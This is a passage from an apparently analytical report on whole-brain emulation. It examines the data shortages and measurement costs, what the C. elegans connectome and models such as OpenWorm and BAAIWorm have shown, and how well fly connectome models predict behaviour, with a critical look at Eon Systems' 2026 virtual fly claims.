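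In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of about 67,000 neurons in the mouse's visual cortex, using wiring data and measurements of single cells, synapses and activity in living animals. They trained it only on brief responses to moving striped patterns, yet it also reproduced responses to new contrasts and natural scenes, which a model that had merely memorised its training data could not have done. But predicting how cells will change after months of seeing such pictures is harder than predicting how they respond to a new one.

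The difficulty for a human em is getting the recordings. Researchers could record from a small subset of a fly's neurons, but recordings in people cover so few cells that modellers would have to learn from animals how structure relates to function and assume that the same relationship holds in humans.

### The 2007 poll and the shortage of data

Sandberg and Bostrom describe an informal poll at the 2007 Oxford workshop in which participants generally preferred levels 4 to 6, which range from spiking neurons to the chemistry of metabolism. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought early emulations might need elements from levels 8 and 9, which cover protein complexes, though mature ones could mostly run at levels 4 and 5. John Fiala thought capturing an individual brain required at least level 4, and probably level 6 or finer to include everything its ion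 channels and internal chemistry contribute. Others put the minimum for an individual at level 5.

The group was small. The roadmap thanks 13 participants by name, including Hanson and several philosophers. The poll is a useful record of what people close to the idea expected, but weak evidence about brains.

The participants also agreed on a scan resolution of 5 nanometres per image point, with slices 50 nanometres thick. This is fine enough to follow the thinnest fibres. However, levels 5 and 6 include ion channels and chemical concentrations, which electron microscope images at that resolution mostly do not show. The plan therefore needs either extra chemical labels or a reliable way to infer chemistry from shape.

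By 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues considered the lack of data a more fundamental limit than computing, and called current models "severely data-constrained". Very few datasets combine wiring and activity from the same animal, and those that do often lack information about the molecules at each synapse. Passively watching a brain is often not enough to determine a model's settings either, as the example of neurons A and B shows. Zanichelli and colleagues want experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off and measure the effects.

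Ruohan Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a review of "digital twin" brains, models that track a particular living person over time. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* reports that they propose ranking models by how much biological data constrains them rather than by how many neurons they contain. A digital twin would need repeated measurements of the person to stay accurate. A destructive scan leaves no living brain to measure, so an em would have to change accurately without such corrections.

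### Measuring how synapses learn

To find the rules of learning, researchers need many examples of how a given type of neuron responds to a given set of inputs. Whole-brain scans of living people cannot provide these examples, because each point in the image averages thousands of neurons or more, and many different rules could produce the same average. The remaining options are to grow neurons in the laboratory or simulate their molecules.

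In the laboratory, technicians would grow neurons from stem cells, stimulate them in a controlled chemical environment, preserve them after a chosen time and read out their molecules. The readout destroys the cells, so each measurement shows only one moment. A simulation would show every moment, which might reduce the number of measurements needed by a factor of 10 to 100, but each simulated measurement would cost far more than a laboratory one. In 2025, Bartol and colleagues used about 2,400 processor-core hours to simulate ten seconds of a single chemical pathway in one dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a dendrite that receives a synapse. Simulating an hour would take 360 times as many core hours. Including the other pathways might multiply that by another 10 to 100, for a total of roughly 9 million to 90 million core hours per measurement.

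The costs below are rough. The simulation column assumes that programmers first adapt the software to run efficiently on graphics processors.

| Measurements | Laboratory neurons | Molecular simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About $5 million | $200 million to $20 billion |
| 1 million | About $100 million | $20 billion to $2 trillion |
| 100 million | $5 billion to $10 billion | $2 trillion to $200 trillion |

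Nobody knows which row applies. Suppose there are 1,000 types of neuron, and researchers test each with ten patterns of input, in ten chemical environments, at ten points in time. That makes a million measurements. But if the effects of five diffusing chemicals depend on one another, and each chemical needs testing at three levels, there are 243 environments instead of ten. The total rises to 24 million measurements, which would cost roughly $0.7 billion to $2.4 billion at $30 to $100 each. Neurons in a dish may also learn differently from neurons in a brain, and more measurements in dishes would not reveal the difference.

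Researchers might have to do most of this work only once, since people differ more in their wiring than in the rules by which synapses change. Gene variants would still require adjustments. Researchers could rerun a good enough simulation with a person's own versions of the relevant proteins, but if they used laboratory neurons, they would probably need new experiments on cells with different genes.

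### An experiment to find the required level

Zanichelli and colleagues propose using small animals to find out which details a faithful model needs. Researchers would record as many neurons as possible while stimulating some of them, then scan the same animal's wiring and molecules and build models of it at several levels of detail. Each model would have to predict the effects of stimulation that the modellers had not used to fit it. The required level would be the least detailed one whose errors were no larger than the animal's own variation from trial to trial.

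Some evidence suggests that this kind of test can separate useful details from unnecessary ones. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compared a standard neural network with versions that included features such as spiking and separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Some but not all of these features improved predictions of what happened when researchers used light to disturb neurons in living mice.

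Removing biological details one at a time could mislead, because some may be dispensable individually but necessary together. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which proposes a way to find out which neurons a connectome model can do without, notes that this is true of some neurons. Testing every combination of just ten details would require 1,024 models. *ApproxBrain* also proposes passing a reduced model only if it works across the whole range of plausible values for the unknown settings, to guard against a model that fits only because of a lucky choice of values.

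The experiment would have to include learning, but the scan kills the animal, so nobody can compare its later learning with the model's. Researchers could instead train some animals to approach a smell and others to avoid it, scan them all, and give the scans to modellers who do not know which is which. A model detailed enough to capture memory should show the preference its animal was trained to have. The researchers could then teach the models something new and compare their progress with that of living animals of the same species.

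If the models kept improving with every added level of detail, that would be evidence against scale separation. If they stopped improving at level 5, that would support the majority view from 2007, at least for that species. The result might not apply to people, since few of the worm's neurons are thought to fire spikes, and a human neuron's larger dendrites may have functions that a fly's lack.

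## Why animals are expected first, and what the worm has shown

Researchers can experiment on small animals long before they could attempt a person, and Sandberg and Bostrom arranged their 2008 roadmap accordingly. In the first phase, laboratories work on small pieces of tissue and partial models to find out what level of detail an emulation needs and how much of a cell's behaviour a scan can reveal. The second phase starts once an automated pipeline can turn brain tissue into a running model, and the main task then is to apply the same methods to larger brains.

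| Step | What it would show |
|---|---|
| A worm, or another animal with a fixed set of nerve cells | The pipeline can turn a scan of a whole nervous system into a working model |
| A snail or an insect | The model behaves appropriately and learns, and a response trained before the scan survives it |
| A mouse or a rat | The method can handle the anatomy of a mammal's brain |
| A larger mammal | How well individuality, memories and skills survive, and what safety problems arise |
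| A human | People can interact with the emulation |

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish these steps from an "organism simulation", a model of a whole animal built from general knowledge of its species. An emulation has to come from a scan of one particular animal. Memory is a good test of the difference, because a response that an animal learned in training is not part of its species' standard wiring. An emulation that keeps the response has captured something specific to that animal.

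### How much warning animals would give

Animal emulations would also warn people that human ones were coming. To estimate how early, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that computing power is the last obstacle and that a brain's computing needs are proportional to its number of synapses. If computing power per dollar grows tenfold every D years, and an animal has a fraction r of the synapses in a human brain, then its emulation becomes affordable earlier by:

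lead time = D × log<sub>10</sub>(1 / r)

A mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human, so emulating a human requires three more tenfold gains in computing power. By the roadmap's estimates, each tenfold gain takes 3.7 years for supercomputers and 6.4 years for ordinary computers.

| Animal | Share of human synapses | Tenfold gains needed | Lead at 3.7 years each | Lead at 6.4 years each |
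|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque | 14% | 0.85 | 3.2 years | 5.5 years |
| Cat | 3% | 1.52 | 5.6 years | 9.7 years |
| Rat | 0.26% | 2.59 | 9.6 years | 16.5 years |
| Mouse | 0.1% | 3 | 11.1 years | 19.2 years |

How much warning mouse emulations would give before human ones depends more on the pace of computing than on exact synapse counts. If mice had twice as many synapses as estimated, their lead would shrink by only one to two years. Slower progress in computing would lengthen it.

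The roadmap also puts honeybee emulation 30 to 51 years ahead of human emulation, which looks like a mistake. That range matches a comparison of the bee's 950,000 neurons with the human brain's 10<sup>14</sup> synapses. Comparing neurons with neurons gives a lead of about 19 to 32 years.

The calculation fails if computing is not the last obstacle. If laboratories already have good scanners and computers powerful enough for a human brain, and lack only the rules by which synapses learn, a mouse brain's smaller computing needs will not let it be emulated any earlier. Once somebody finds those rules, the warning will last only as long as it takes to scan a human brain and check the model. In djbinder's schedule, which assumes superintelligent AI, the human scan takes two to four months after the test on mice.

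A late breakthrough in scan resolution would have much the same effect. If scanners are sharp enough but slow, the length of the warning depends on how much investors spend. By Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, a human brain is roughly 3,000 times as large as a mouse's, so a set of microscopes that scanned a mouse brain in a month would need about 250 years for a human one. Investors could shorten this by buying thousands more microscopes. Sandberg and Bostrom expect major investors to want solid demonstrations first, so a convincing mouse emulation might attract the money that brings a human one sooner.

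Computing stopped being the obstacle to emulating the worm *C. elegans* about thirty years ago. The roadmap estimated that a million dollars would buy enough computing to emulate a human brain with compartment models in 2033 on the supercomputer trend, or in 2068 on the trend for ordinary computers. The worm has about 5,000 chemical synapses, against the roadmap's figure of 10<sup>15</sup> for a human, so the same money would have bought enough computing for a worm 42 years earlier on the first trend, in 1991, and 72 years earlier on the second, in 1996.

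### A map made from several worms

*C. elegans* is about a millimetre long. It crawls forwards and backwards, follows chemical gradients, has sleep-like states, and learns to associate smells with food or harm. Because it can learn, researchers could give it the memory test that the roadmap reserves for snails and insects.

John White and colleagues published the first map of the worm's nervous system in 1986, after 15 years of work. Their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, was too limited for the job, so they traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed microscope images. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the cost at $16,500 per neuron in 2025 money, or about $5 million in total. The map contained about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that let current pass from one cell to another.

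The images came from three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male, so the map does not describe any single worm. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* adds that the map left a major gap among the neurons of the ventral cord, which runs along the body. People who tried to complete the map had assumed, without justification, that some neurons were typical of others.

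Later teams filled the gaps and mapped about ten individual worms. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, although the neurons that touch each other are mostly the same. Nobody knows how much these differences affect behaviour. A composite map might be enough to model a typical worm, but it could not show what a particular worm had learned.

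### OpenWorm

The Virtual *C. elegans* project of 2005, an early attempt at a digital worm, simulated how the worm controls its movements. Its builders had to use machine learning to guess the electrical properties that nobody had measured.

OpenWorm, which volunteers and academics launched in 2011, is much broader. One of its programs, c302, uses the connectome to build models of the neurons and muscles, at levels of detail ranging from point neurons to compartment models. Another program simulates the body and the fluid around it. Together they produce basic crawling. The project also developed software that compares the model's movements with videos of real worms and its neural activity with recordings.

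Laboratories had recorded from only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the modellers filled in the rest from similar channels in other species. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the neurons drive the body but receive no signals from it. A living worm senses how its body is bending and what it is touching, but the model cannot react to either.

*EurekaBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI systems that do scientific research, has since used c302 for six problems about the worm. The AI can inject current into simulated neurons, cut connections or change their strength, and record what happens. An AI that solves these problems has learned how c302 works, but the real worm may work differently.

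### Signals that the wiring does not predict

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested how well the worm's wiring predicts how signals travel. They bred worms in which a pulse of light could activate one chosen neuron, and in which every neuron glowed more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds they activated a neuron and recorded how the others responded. Using 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, met their strict standard for showing that a signal passed from one neuron to the other. Many neurons with a direct connection on the map consistently did not respond to each other.

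A signal can also travel through other neurons on the way, so counting direct connections is not a fair test of the map. Randi and colleagues therefore built a computer model from the connectome, estimated from gene activity which synapses excite and which inhibit, and activated the same neurons in the model. Pairs with strong predicted responses did tend to have stronger measured ones. To judge the overall fit, they used a standard score:

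R<sup>2</sup> = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average response)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that guesses the average response for every pair scores 0. The model based on wiring scored below 0. Randi and colleagues then set the strength and sign of each connection to best fit the measurements, without adding connections missing from the map. The fit improved but was still poor.

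Chemical signals that diffuse between neurons are part of the explanation. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release neuropeptides and some other diffusing signals. Fewer pairs of neurons responded to each other, and the responses agreed better with the wiring, though still not well. In normal worms, some of these signals took effect in less than a second, often between neurons with no direct connection. They can also reverse the effect that the wiring suggests. For example, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with glutamate, but excites it with a neuropeptide.

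The experiment has limits. The worms could not move around, and the genetic changes made them less active than normal. The same pair of neurons could respond differently from one trial or worm to the next, sometimes with the opposite sign. The computer model also relied on common assumptions about timing, so some of the mismatch may come from the model rather than the map. But the measured signals predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did, which would be surprising if those signals were mostly noise.

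Other studies differ on how much the wiring explains. Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, cite a recent analysis that found physical connections do capture causal relationships between neurons. By contrast, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* used a wiring-based model to find groups of neurons that act together, and these groups differed from the six communities that other researchers had found in measured signals. The comparison is only approximate because the model and the measurements did not cover the same set of neurons.

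The atlas is strong evidence against emulating a worm from its wiring alone, but weaker evidence against emulating one from a more complete scan, because diffusing chemicals also leave traces that such a scan might detect. Randi and colleagues often found that when signals passed between unconnected neurons, one neuron made a neuropeptide and the other had a receptor for it. Researchers have now identified 461 pairs of neuropeptides and matching receptors. As of 2025, however, Zanichelli and colleagues knew of no worm simulation that included neuropeptides.

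### BAAIWorm and more recent models

Zhao and colleagues' BAAIWorm (2024) supplied the feedback that OpenWorm lacked. Its simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical attractant and senses the change as it moves. The model has 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long, with 14 types of ion channel. The worm's body has 96 muscles and is simulated in real time.

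Zhao and colleagues checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings and estimated the others from neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until the activity of pairs of neurons was correlated much as it is in a living worm. The mean squared error of these correlations was 0.076, so a typical correlation was off by about 0.28 (the square root of 0.076) on a scale from −1 to 1. Since they had tuned the synapses to produce this match, even a close one would not show that the synapses were right. The model crawled less well when they removed synapses or gap junctions, which confirms that it uses its wiring but not that a real worm uses the wiring in the same way.

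BAAIWorm includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons and reproduces one kind of behaviour. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) therefore classifies it as a model of a specific behaviour rather than a complete digital twin of the nervous system.

Simeon and colleagues (2024) ignored the biology and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, which makes the networks simulations rather than emulations. Their best models predicted the next 20 to 30 measurements, or roughly 20 seconds of activity. Each doubling of the training data reduced the error by a factor of 1.57, so five doublings would reduce it about ninefold. They therefore estimated that predicting 180 measurements instead of 20 would require recordings from about 8,400 worms. They seem to have assumed that a ninefold smaller error makes predictions last nine times as long. If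 the worm's nervous system is chaotic, small errors grow exponentially, and even 8,400 worms might be far too few.

Morrison and Young took a narrower problem, the switch between crawling forwards and backwards. They modelled 15 neurons that experiments had linked to these movements and supplied the activity of 112 others from recordings. Each of the 15 has an activity level x<sub>i</sub>, which changes according to:

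τ dx<sub>i</sub>/dt = f<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) + β Σ W<sub>ij</sub>(x<sub>j</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>) + Σ A<sub>ij</sub> σ(x<sub>j</sub>)

The first term on the right lets a neuron settle at either a low or a high level. The second represents gap junctions, which pull connected neurons towards the same level. The third represents synapses, which excite or inhibit the receiving neuron only while the sending neuron is active. The connectome supplied the gap junctions' relative strengths and showed which neurons have synapses between them. Morrison and Young estimated the strengths and signs of the synapses from 22 sets of recordings.

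The model switches direction at irregular intervals, as living worms do, whereas some earlier models settled into a repeating cycle. But the recorded input already contains information about when a real worm turned, so the 15 neurons do not produce the behaviour by themselves. The model also leaves out the signals that these neurons send back to the other neurons in a living worm. Morrison and Young had to omit two types of neuron strongly linked to movement because the recordings did not include them.

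### Does the worm refute the method?

Sceptics often bring up the worm. As Schons summarises their argument, researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986 and there is "still no convincing digital worm", so they can hardly hope to emulate anything larger. He agrees that the models' behaviour is limited and often inaccurate, but thinks their builders achieved a lot with little money.

The record supports Schons's explanation for the slow progress. The roadmap required both a map and the electrical properties of every cell and synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that these properties were missing for the worm, probably because its neurons are so small, though they saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate. To measure a neuron's voltage precisely, a technician has to cut through the worm's tough outer layer and hold it still, and can record from only one or a few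 cells at a time. Researchers could not control worm neurons with light until 2005, and a crawling worm bends so much that software struggles to keep track of which neuron is which.

One of the best recent datasets, by Atanas and colleagues (2023), covers about 150 head neurons in about 60 freely moving worms. Each session lasted 16 minutes, with fewer than two measurements a second. Zanichelli and colleagues know of no recording that covers 90 per cent of the worm's neurons at once.

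Organisation was also a problem. Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for many years, said in 2021 that the field needed a single institute to bring its specialists together. As of 2025 nobody had set one up, and modellers were still combining data that separate laboratories had collected for other purposes.

Work on the worm has not ruled out emulation, because nobody has carried out the full procedure on one. But it does weaken the case for the early optimism. Forty years of work on the simplest nervous system anyone has mapped in full have added to the list of things a model needs, including fast chemical signals that the wiring does not show. Recording would be even harder in humans. Researchers can breed worms with glowing neurons and activate them one at a time, which they could not do throughout a human brain. A human emulation would therefore need a reliable way to infer function from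 a scan, and nobody has shown this for even a worm.

In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. Researchers could use these data to build a model and test whether the known ingredients are enough to reproduce the worm's behaviour. To support the case for human emulation, they would then have to scan a new worm and predict its responses without recording from it first. If they failed even after including the neuropeptides and measuring the cells' electrical properties, the sceptics' argument would be much stronger.

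Emulating the worm would not show that mammal brains can be emulated either, because most of the worm's neurons use graded signals instead of spikes and it relies unusually heavily on diffusing chemicals. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed for skipping the worm and starting with a more complex invertebrate, such as a freshwater snail or a fruit fly. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons likewise writes that the first emulations of simple animals, namely fruit flies and fish larvae, could arrive within years.

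## What the fruit fly's wiring diagram can predict

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, and it can walk, fly and form long-term memories. The worm's wiring was a poor guide to how signals travel through its nervous system, but a model built from little more than the fly's wiring predicts parts of two simple behaviours, feeding and grooming, surprisingly well.

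### FlyWire and later maps

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents FlyWire, the first connectome of a whole adult fly brain. It contains 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million chemical synapses, all from one female. Another team had already sliced the brain and photographed it with an electron microscope. Software traced the neurons through the images, and people then spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. Fly laboratories first corrected the neurons they were studying, and teams at Princeton and Cambridge did most of the rest with help from volunteers.

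As a check, proofreaders went over 826 neurons again. The old and new versions matched at 99.2 per cent, measured by volume. The finest twigs are much less complete. Software had detected about 130 million synapses, and proofreaders had attached 93.7 per cent of the sending sides to a neuron but only 44.7 per cent of the receiving sides. A synapse is only useful to a modeller if both sides belong to known neurons:

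130 million × 0.937 × 0.447 ≈ 54 million

The map therefore lacks more than half of the synapses that the software found. Strong connections usually still appear in the map because they consist of many synapses. But the share of attached synapses varies between brain regions, so the map may not preserve the relative strengths of connections.

Dorkenwald and colleagues report that the numbers of each cell type and the strong connections largely agree with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain. One fly is therefore a good guide to others in most of the brain. The main exception is the mushroom body, which flies need for learning about smells. Its principal neurons vary greatly between individuals, and some of their connections look almost random.

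The FlyWire connectome stops at the neck, so it includes the upper parts of the 1,303 neurons that run down to the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, but not the circuits they reach there. In 2025, Bates and colleagues released a connectome of a brain and nerve cord together, and Berg and colleagues released one of a male's whole central nervous system. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) write that the fly is the only legged animal whose brain and nerve cord have both been mapped almost completely.

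### A model with one fitted number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier version of FlyWire, with 127,400 neurons, into a running model. They built it as follows:

1. Every neuron is a point neuron with the same electrical properties. It rests at −52 millivolts and fires when its voltage reaches −45.
2. The sign of a neuron's connections comes from software that predicts its neurotransmitter from the microscope images. If more than half of a neuron's output sites appear to release GABA or glutamate, the neuron inhibits others. Otherwise it excites them.
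3. The strength of a connection comes from counting its synapses. The weight from neuron j to neuron i is w<sub>ji</sub> = ±(number of synapses) × 0.275 millivolts.
4. When neuron j fires, w<sub>ji</sub> is added to the input g<sub>i</sub> of neuron i after 1.8 milliseconds. The input then fades while it pushes the voltage v<sub>i</sub> up or down:

dv<sub>i</sub>/dt = (g<sub>i</sub> − (v<sub>i</sub> − V<sub>rest</sub>)) / 20 ms,  dg<sub>i</sub>/dt = −g<sub>i</sub> / 5 ms

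According to these equations, a single synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts. About 160 excitatory synapses must act together to make a resting neuron fire. Since most connections have fewer than ten synapses, a neuron usually needs input from many others, or several spikes in quick succession, to fire.

Shiu and colleagues fitted only one number, the scale of 0.275 millivolts. They chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the base of the proboscis, the tube a fly eats through. The fitting therefore built in the model's basic response to sugar but not its account of which neurons carry the signal.

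The wiring mattered much more than the choice of scale. Raising or lowering the scale by 30 per cent, and adjusting the sensory input to compensate, reduced the model's overall accuracy from 91 per cent to 88 or 85. After the connection strengths were shuffled at random, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all 100 for the real wiring. This comparison somewhat favours the real wiring, since the scale had been fitted to it.

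### Testing the predictions in living flies

In the model, every neuron is silent until something stimulates it. Shiu and colleagues made the sugar-sensing neurons fire and recorded which others fired in response. At 10 spikes a second, 45 neurons responded, and at 200 spikes a second, 455 did. Earlier experiments had found ten cell types that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. All ten responded in the model, and eight could activate MN9. The model was worse at identifying the cell types that feeding depends on. Silencing five of the ten makes living flies less likely to extend the proboscis, but only three of those five had a large effect when silenced in the model.

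In a larger test, Shiu and colleagues used flies bred so that red light would activate one chosen cell type. They tried 106 cell types, with ten flies for each, and checked whether the base of the proboscis moved.

| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model identified 10 of the 14 cell types that move the proboscis and wrongly predicted movement for only one other. That is more impressive than its overall accuracy of 95 per cent (101 of 106 cell types), because answering "no movement" every time would have scored 87 per cent.

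Some of the other predictions were new. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to weakly salty food. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding but could not override a strong taste of sugar. Living flies behaved the same way. Activating the neurons made flies less likely to extend the proboscis to a weak sugar solution, but did not stop them from responding to one 20 times stronger. The model also correctly predicted, for nine of eleven cell types, whether silencing them would reduce the response to water.

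Grooming was a more independent test, because the scale had been fitted to feeding. A fly brushes its antennae when something touches them. Shiu and colleagues activated 147 touch-sensing neurons in the model, which identified the four cell types already known to control this behaviour. Two groups of touch neurons connect directly to one of these types, aBN1, with 103 and 78 synapses. In the model only the group with 103 synapses activated aBN1, and recordings from living flies agreed, although the synapse counts alone would suggest that both groups should. The other group also connects to three neurons that appear to inhibit aBN1. Silencing those three in the model allowed this group to activate aBN1, though nobody had yet tried this in a fly. The connectome therefore contained enough information to show that the surrounding circuit can matter more than a direct connection.

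Shiu and colleagues could check 164 predictions, and 91 per cent held. Without the 106 cell types in the light experiment, 49 of the remaining 58 held, or 84 per cent. Most of these predictions concern whether a neuron or muscle responds at all, or whether a response goes up or down. Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate.

The model fails in some cases because of what it leaves out. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a living fly extend its proboscis, probably because Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron that suppresses feeding. The model doesn't reproduce this because none of its neurons are active to begin with, so there is no inhibition to remove. It also fails for another cell type, Usnea, which seems to depend on a neuropeptide that the model omits. The results also rely on the assumption that glutamate always inhibits. When Shiu and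 colleagues assumed that it excites instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

The fly and worm results differ partly because researchers tested different things. Randi and colleagues measured signals between most pairs of neurons in the worm's head, whereas the fly tests concentrated on two well-studied circuits with clear inputs and outputs. Shiu and colleagues cite the worm results as a reason to expect poor predictions wherever diffusing chemicals carry much of the signaling.

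### Training the missing numbers on a task

Lappalainen and colleagues used training to find the properties that a connectome does not show, instead of giving every neuron the same standard values. Their model covers 64 cell types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with tens of thousands of neurons across the visual field. They took the connections between neurons from the connectome and adjusted the unknown properties until the network could detect motion. The trained network then predicted the activity of neurons throughout the motion pathway, even though they had not trained it on recordings of those neurons.

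The method works only if someone can define the task the circuit performs. Shiu and colleagues make this point about task-trained models, and add that such models have far more free parameters (734 in one case) than their own. Researchers have a good idea of what the motion vision circuit is for, but nobody could write down a comparable task for most of a human brain. Training may also produce parameter values that perform the task but differ from those of the scanned animal.

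### What Eon Systems put together

The video behind Eon Systems' March 2026 claim shows a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Gizmodo quotes the company's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross as writing that this was "not a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology" but a copied brain moving a body. Eon's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes the fly as a combination of existing models: the brain model by Shiu, who now works at Eon; Lappalainen's visual model; and NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints.

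Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain model and reads a few of its output neurons. Those outputs steer the body, and the body's movement changes what the fly senses next.

| Part of the behaviour | What the brain model contributes | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | A signal for forward speed, from a neuron called oDN1 | Leg movements, from controllers trained to imitate living flies |
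| Turning | Signals from two neurons, DNa01 and DNa02 | The same controllers, plus a hand-chosen rule for how sharply to turn |
| Grooming | A signal from neurons that trigger antennal grooming | Foreleg movements, from a trained controller |
| Feeding | Activity in MN9 | The rule that turns this activity into eating |
| Seeing | Visual neurons respond to the scene | Almost no effect on behaviour so far |

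The connectome therefore helps determine when the virtual fly turns, grooms or eats, but not how it moves its legs. In a living fly, the nerve cord controls much of this movement, but Eon Systems had not included it. The demonstration also used just a handful of the more than a thousand neurons that carry signals down from a fly's brain. Eon Systems acknowledge that the virtual fly has no learning and that hunger, hormones and other internal states are largely missing. They describe its visual responses as somewhat "decorative", and say the results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

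Lifelike movement is weak evidence for an accurate brain model, because other virtual flies move convincingly without a connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks and flies using a neural network trained on the movements of living flies. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* notes that the developers of NeuroMechFly had already published a video of their virtual fly, which also used no connectome, behaving much like Eon's.

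Brunton and colleagues demonstrated the problem by connecting a model of a worm's brain, based on its connectome, to a virtual fly's body. They randomly connected 148 sensors on the fly to the model's sensory neurons, then trained an artificial network to translate the activity of its motor neurons into commands for six legs. The virtual fly walked realistically, with joint angles and leg coordination close to those of living flies. A worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot explain this. The trained network had learned to produce walking from whatever activity it received, and Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's. eLife's editors judged the evidence for the basic claim solid but asked for more extensive analysis.

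This is a strong objection to treating Eon's walking as evidence for its brain model, but it is weaker against the grooming and feeding. The worm model's translator could learn any link between neurons and legs, whereas Eon tied particular neurons to behaviours already linked to them in earlier experiments. A random brain attached to the same controllers would probably not activate the grooming neurons whenever dust landed on the antennae. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested the obvious control in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, which is to try a randomly connected connectome and see whether the fly behaves the same way.

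Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the visual model and leads a group at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that without more detail from Eon, nobody could tell whether its model was more accurate than a random network. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said the company was "not even close" to capturing the full brain, according to a copy of a Verge report on TechYes. He also said the model lacked neurotransmitters and connection strengths, but it has rough estimates of both, so this criticism is a little too harsh. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* called for agreed success criteria and ways to measure them. Shiu acknowledged to The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly", and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

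### Where the 95 per cent came from

Many reports said the virtual fly was 95 per cent accurate. An announcement in The Innermost Loop, which Human Progress quotes, gave that figure for how accurately Shiu's 2024 model, which then had no body, predicted motor behaviour. Futurism repeated it as how accurately the model predicted a simulated fly's movements. Gizmodo presented it as how closely the virtual neurons' firing matched that of real neurons, which Shiu and colleagues had not measured.

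Shiu and colleagues' overall figure was 91 per cent, from 164 checks in 2024. Judging by the numbers, the 95 per cent most likely comes from the light experiment, where the model was right about 101 of 106 cell types. They also found that strengthening every synapse by 30 per cent left 95 per cent of the model's predictions unchanged, but that measures stability, not accuracy. In the TechYes report, a critic objected that Eon's post had also failed to explain a 91 per cent figure for the fly's behaviour, which matches the overall figure from 2024. Neither percentage measures how closely the embodied fly behaves like a living one. To measure that, researchers would have to compare its paths, pauses and bouts of grooming with those of living flies in the same surroundings.

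### How close the fly is to an emulation

On Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder, fly research has roughly reached level 1b, a complete scan, at least for the brain's shape and chemical synapses. Shiu's model also partly reaches level 2, because every neuron in it corresponds to a neuron in the scan. But many synapses are missing, as are the electrical connections between neurons, which the images do not show.

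A model that stays silent until somebody stimulates it lacks the basic brain-like activity of level 3, even if it predicts reflexes well or is given a body. Level 4, the full range of a fly's behaviour and learning, is much further away. A level 4 model should, for example, respond differently to the same drop of sugar when hungry than when well fed. The tests so far do not address level 5, the emulation of an individual, because they compared a model of one fly with the behaviour of other flies.

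To learn, a fly emulation would need rules for how its synapses change, especially in the mushroom body. Dopamine signals reward and punishment there, but Shiu's model represents it as ordinary excitation. The emulation would also need the individual fly's wiring, because a standard map is least reliable in the mushroom body.

Flies would suit a blind test in which modellers tell from the scans which animals had learned to approach a smell and which to avoid it. Each emulation should then learn about new smells as a living fly would, and change its response if the reward moved to a different smell. To avoid the problem with Eon's demonstration, all the emulations should have identical bodies and controllers, fixed before anyone sees the scans, so that any difference between them must come from the brain models. Shuffling the connections in the mushroom body should erase the learned preference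 but leave reflexes such as grooming intact.

The modellers would have a 1 in 32 chance of guessing all five flies correctly, and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten. Proofreading ten whole brains at FlyWire's rate would take about 330 person-years, so the experiment would probably have to wait for better tracing software or begin with only the circuits for smell.

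## From zebrafish to mouse

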